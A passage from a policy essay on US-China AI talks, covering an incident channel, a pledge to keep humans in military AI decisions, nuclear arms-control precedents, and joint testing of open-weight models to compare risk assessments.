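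During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The next exchange is due in November, according to China's official list of results (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

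According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

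These agreements fall far short of shared measurement. Governments use an incident channel after something has gone wrong, and each decides what to tell the other. Linked permits would require them to exchange estimates of what might go wrong, with enough evidence to check those estimates. Former American officials told Chow that the talks were valuable because they gave Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can see this too, so it has good reason to keep American assessors out of Chinese laboratories.

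Nuclear arms control took 24 years to get from a hotline to extensive inspections. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty with extensive inspections of each other's missile sites in 1987. Their inspectors could count missiles, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, as linked permit systems would require.

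Governments could begin comparing their risk assessments without inspections by testing open-weight models. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how comparable their results were. American and Chinese assessors could each test the same Chinese open-weight model in their own countries, then compare their scores for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Neither government would have to reveal anything the developer had not already published. However, the exercise would cover only misuse. To agree on the risk of theft or loss of control, each side would eventually have to show the other how its laboratories guard their unreleased models.
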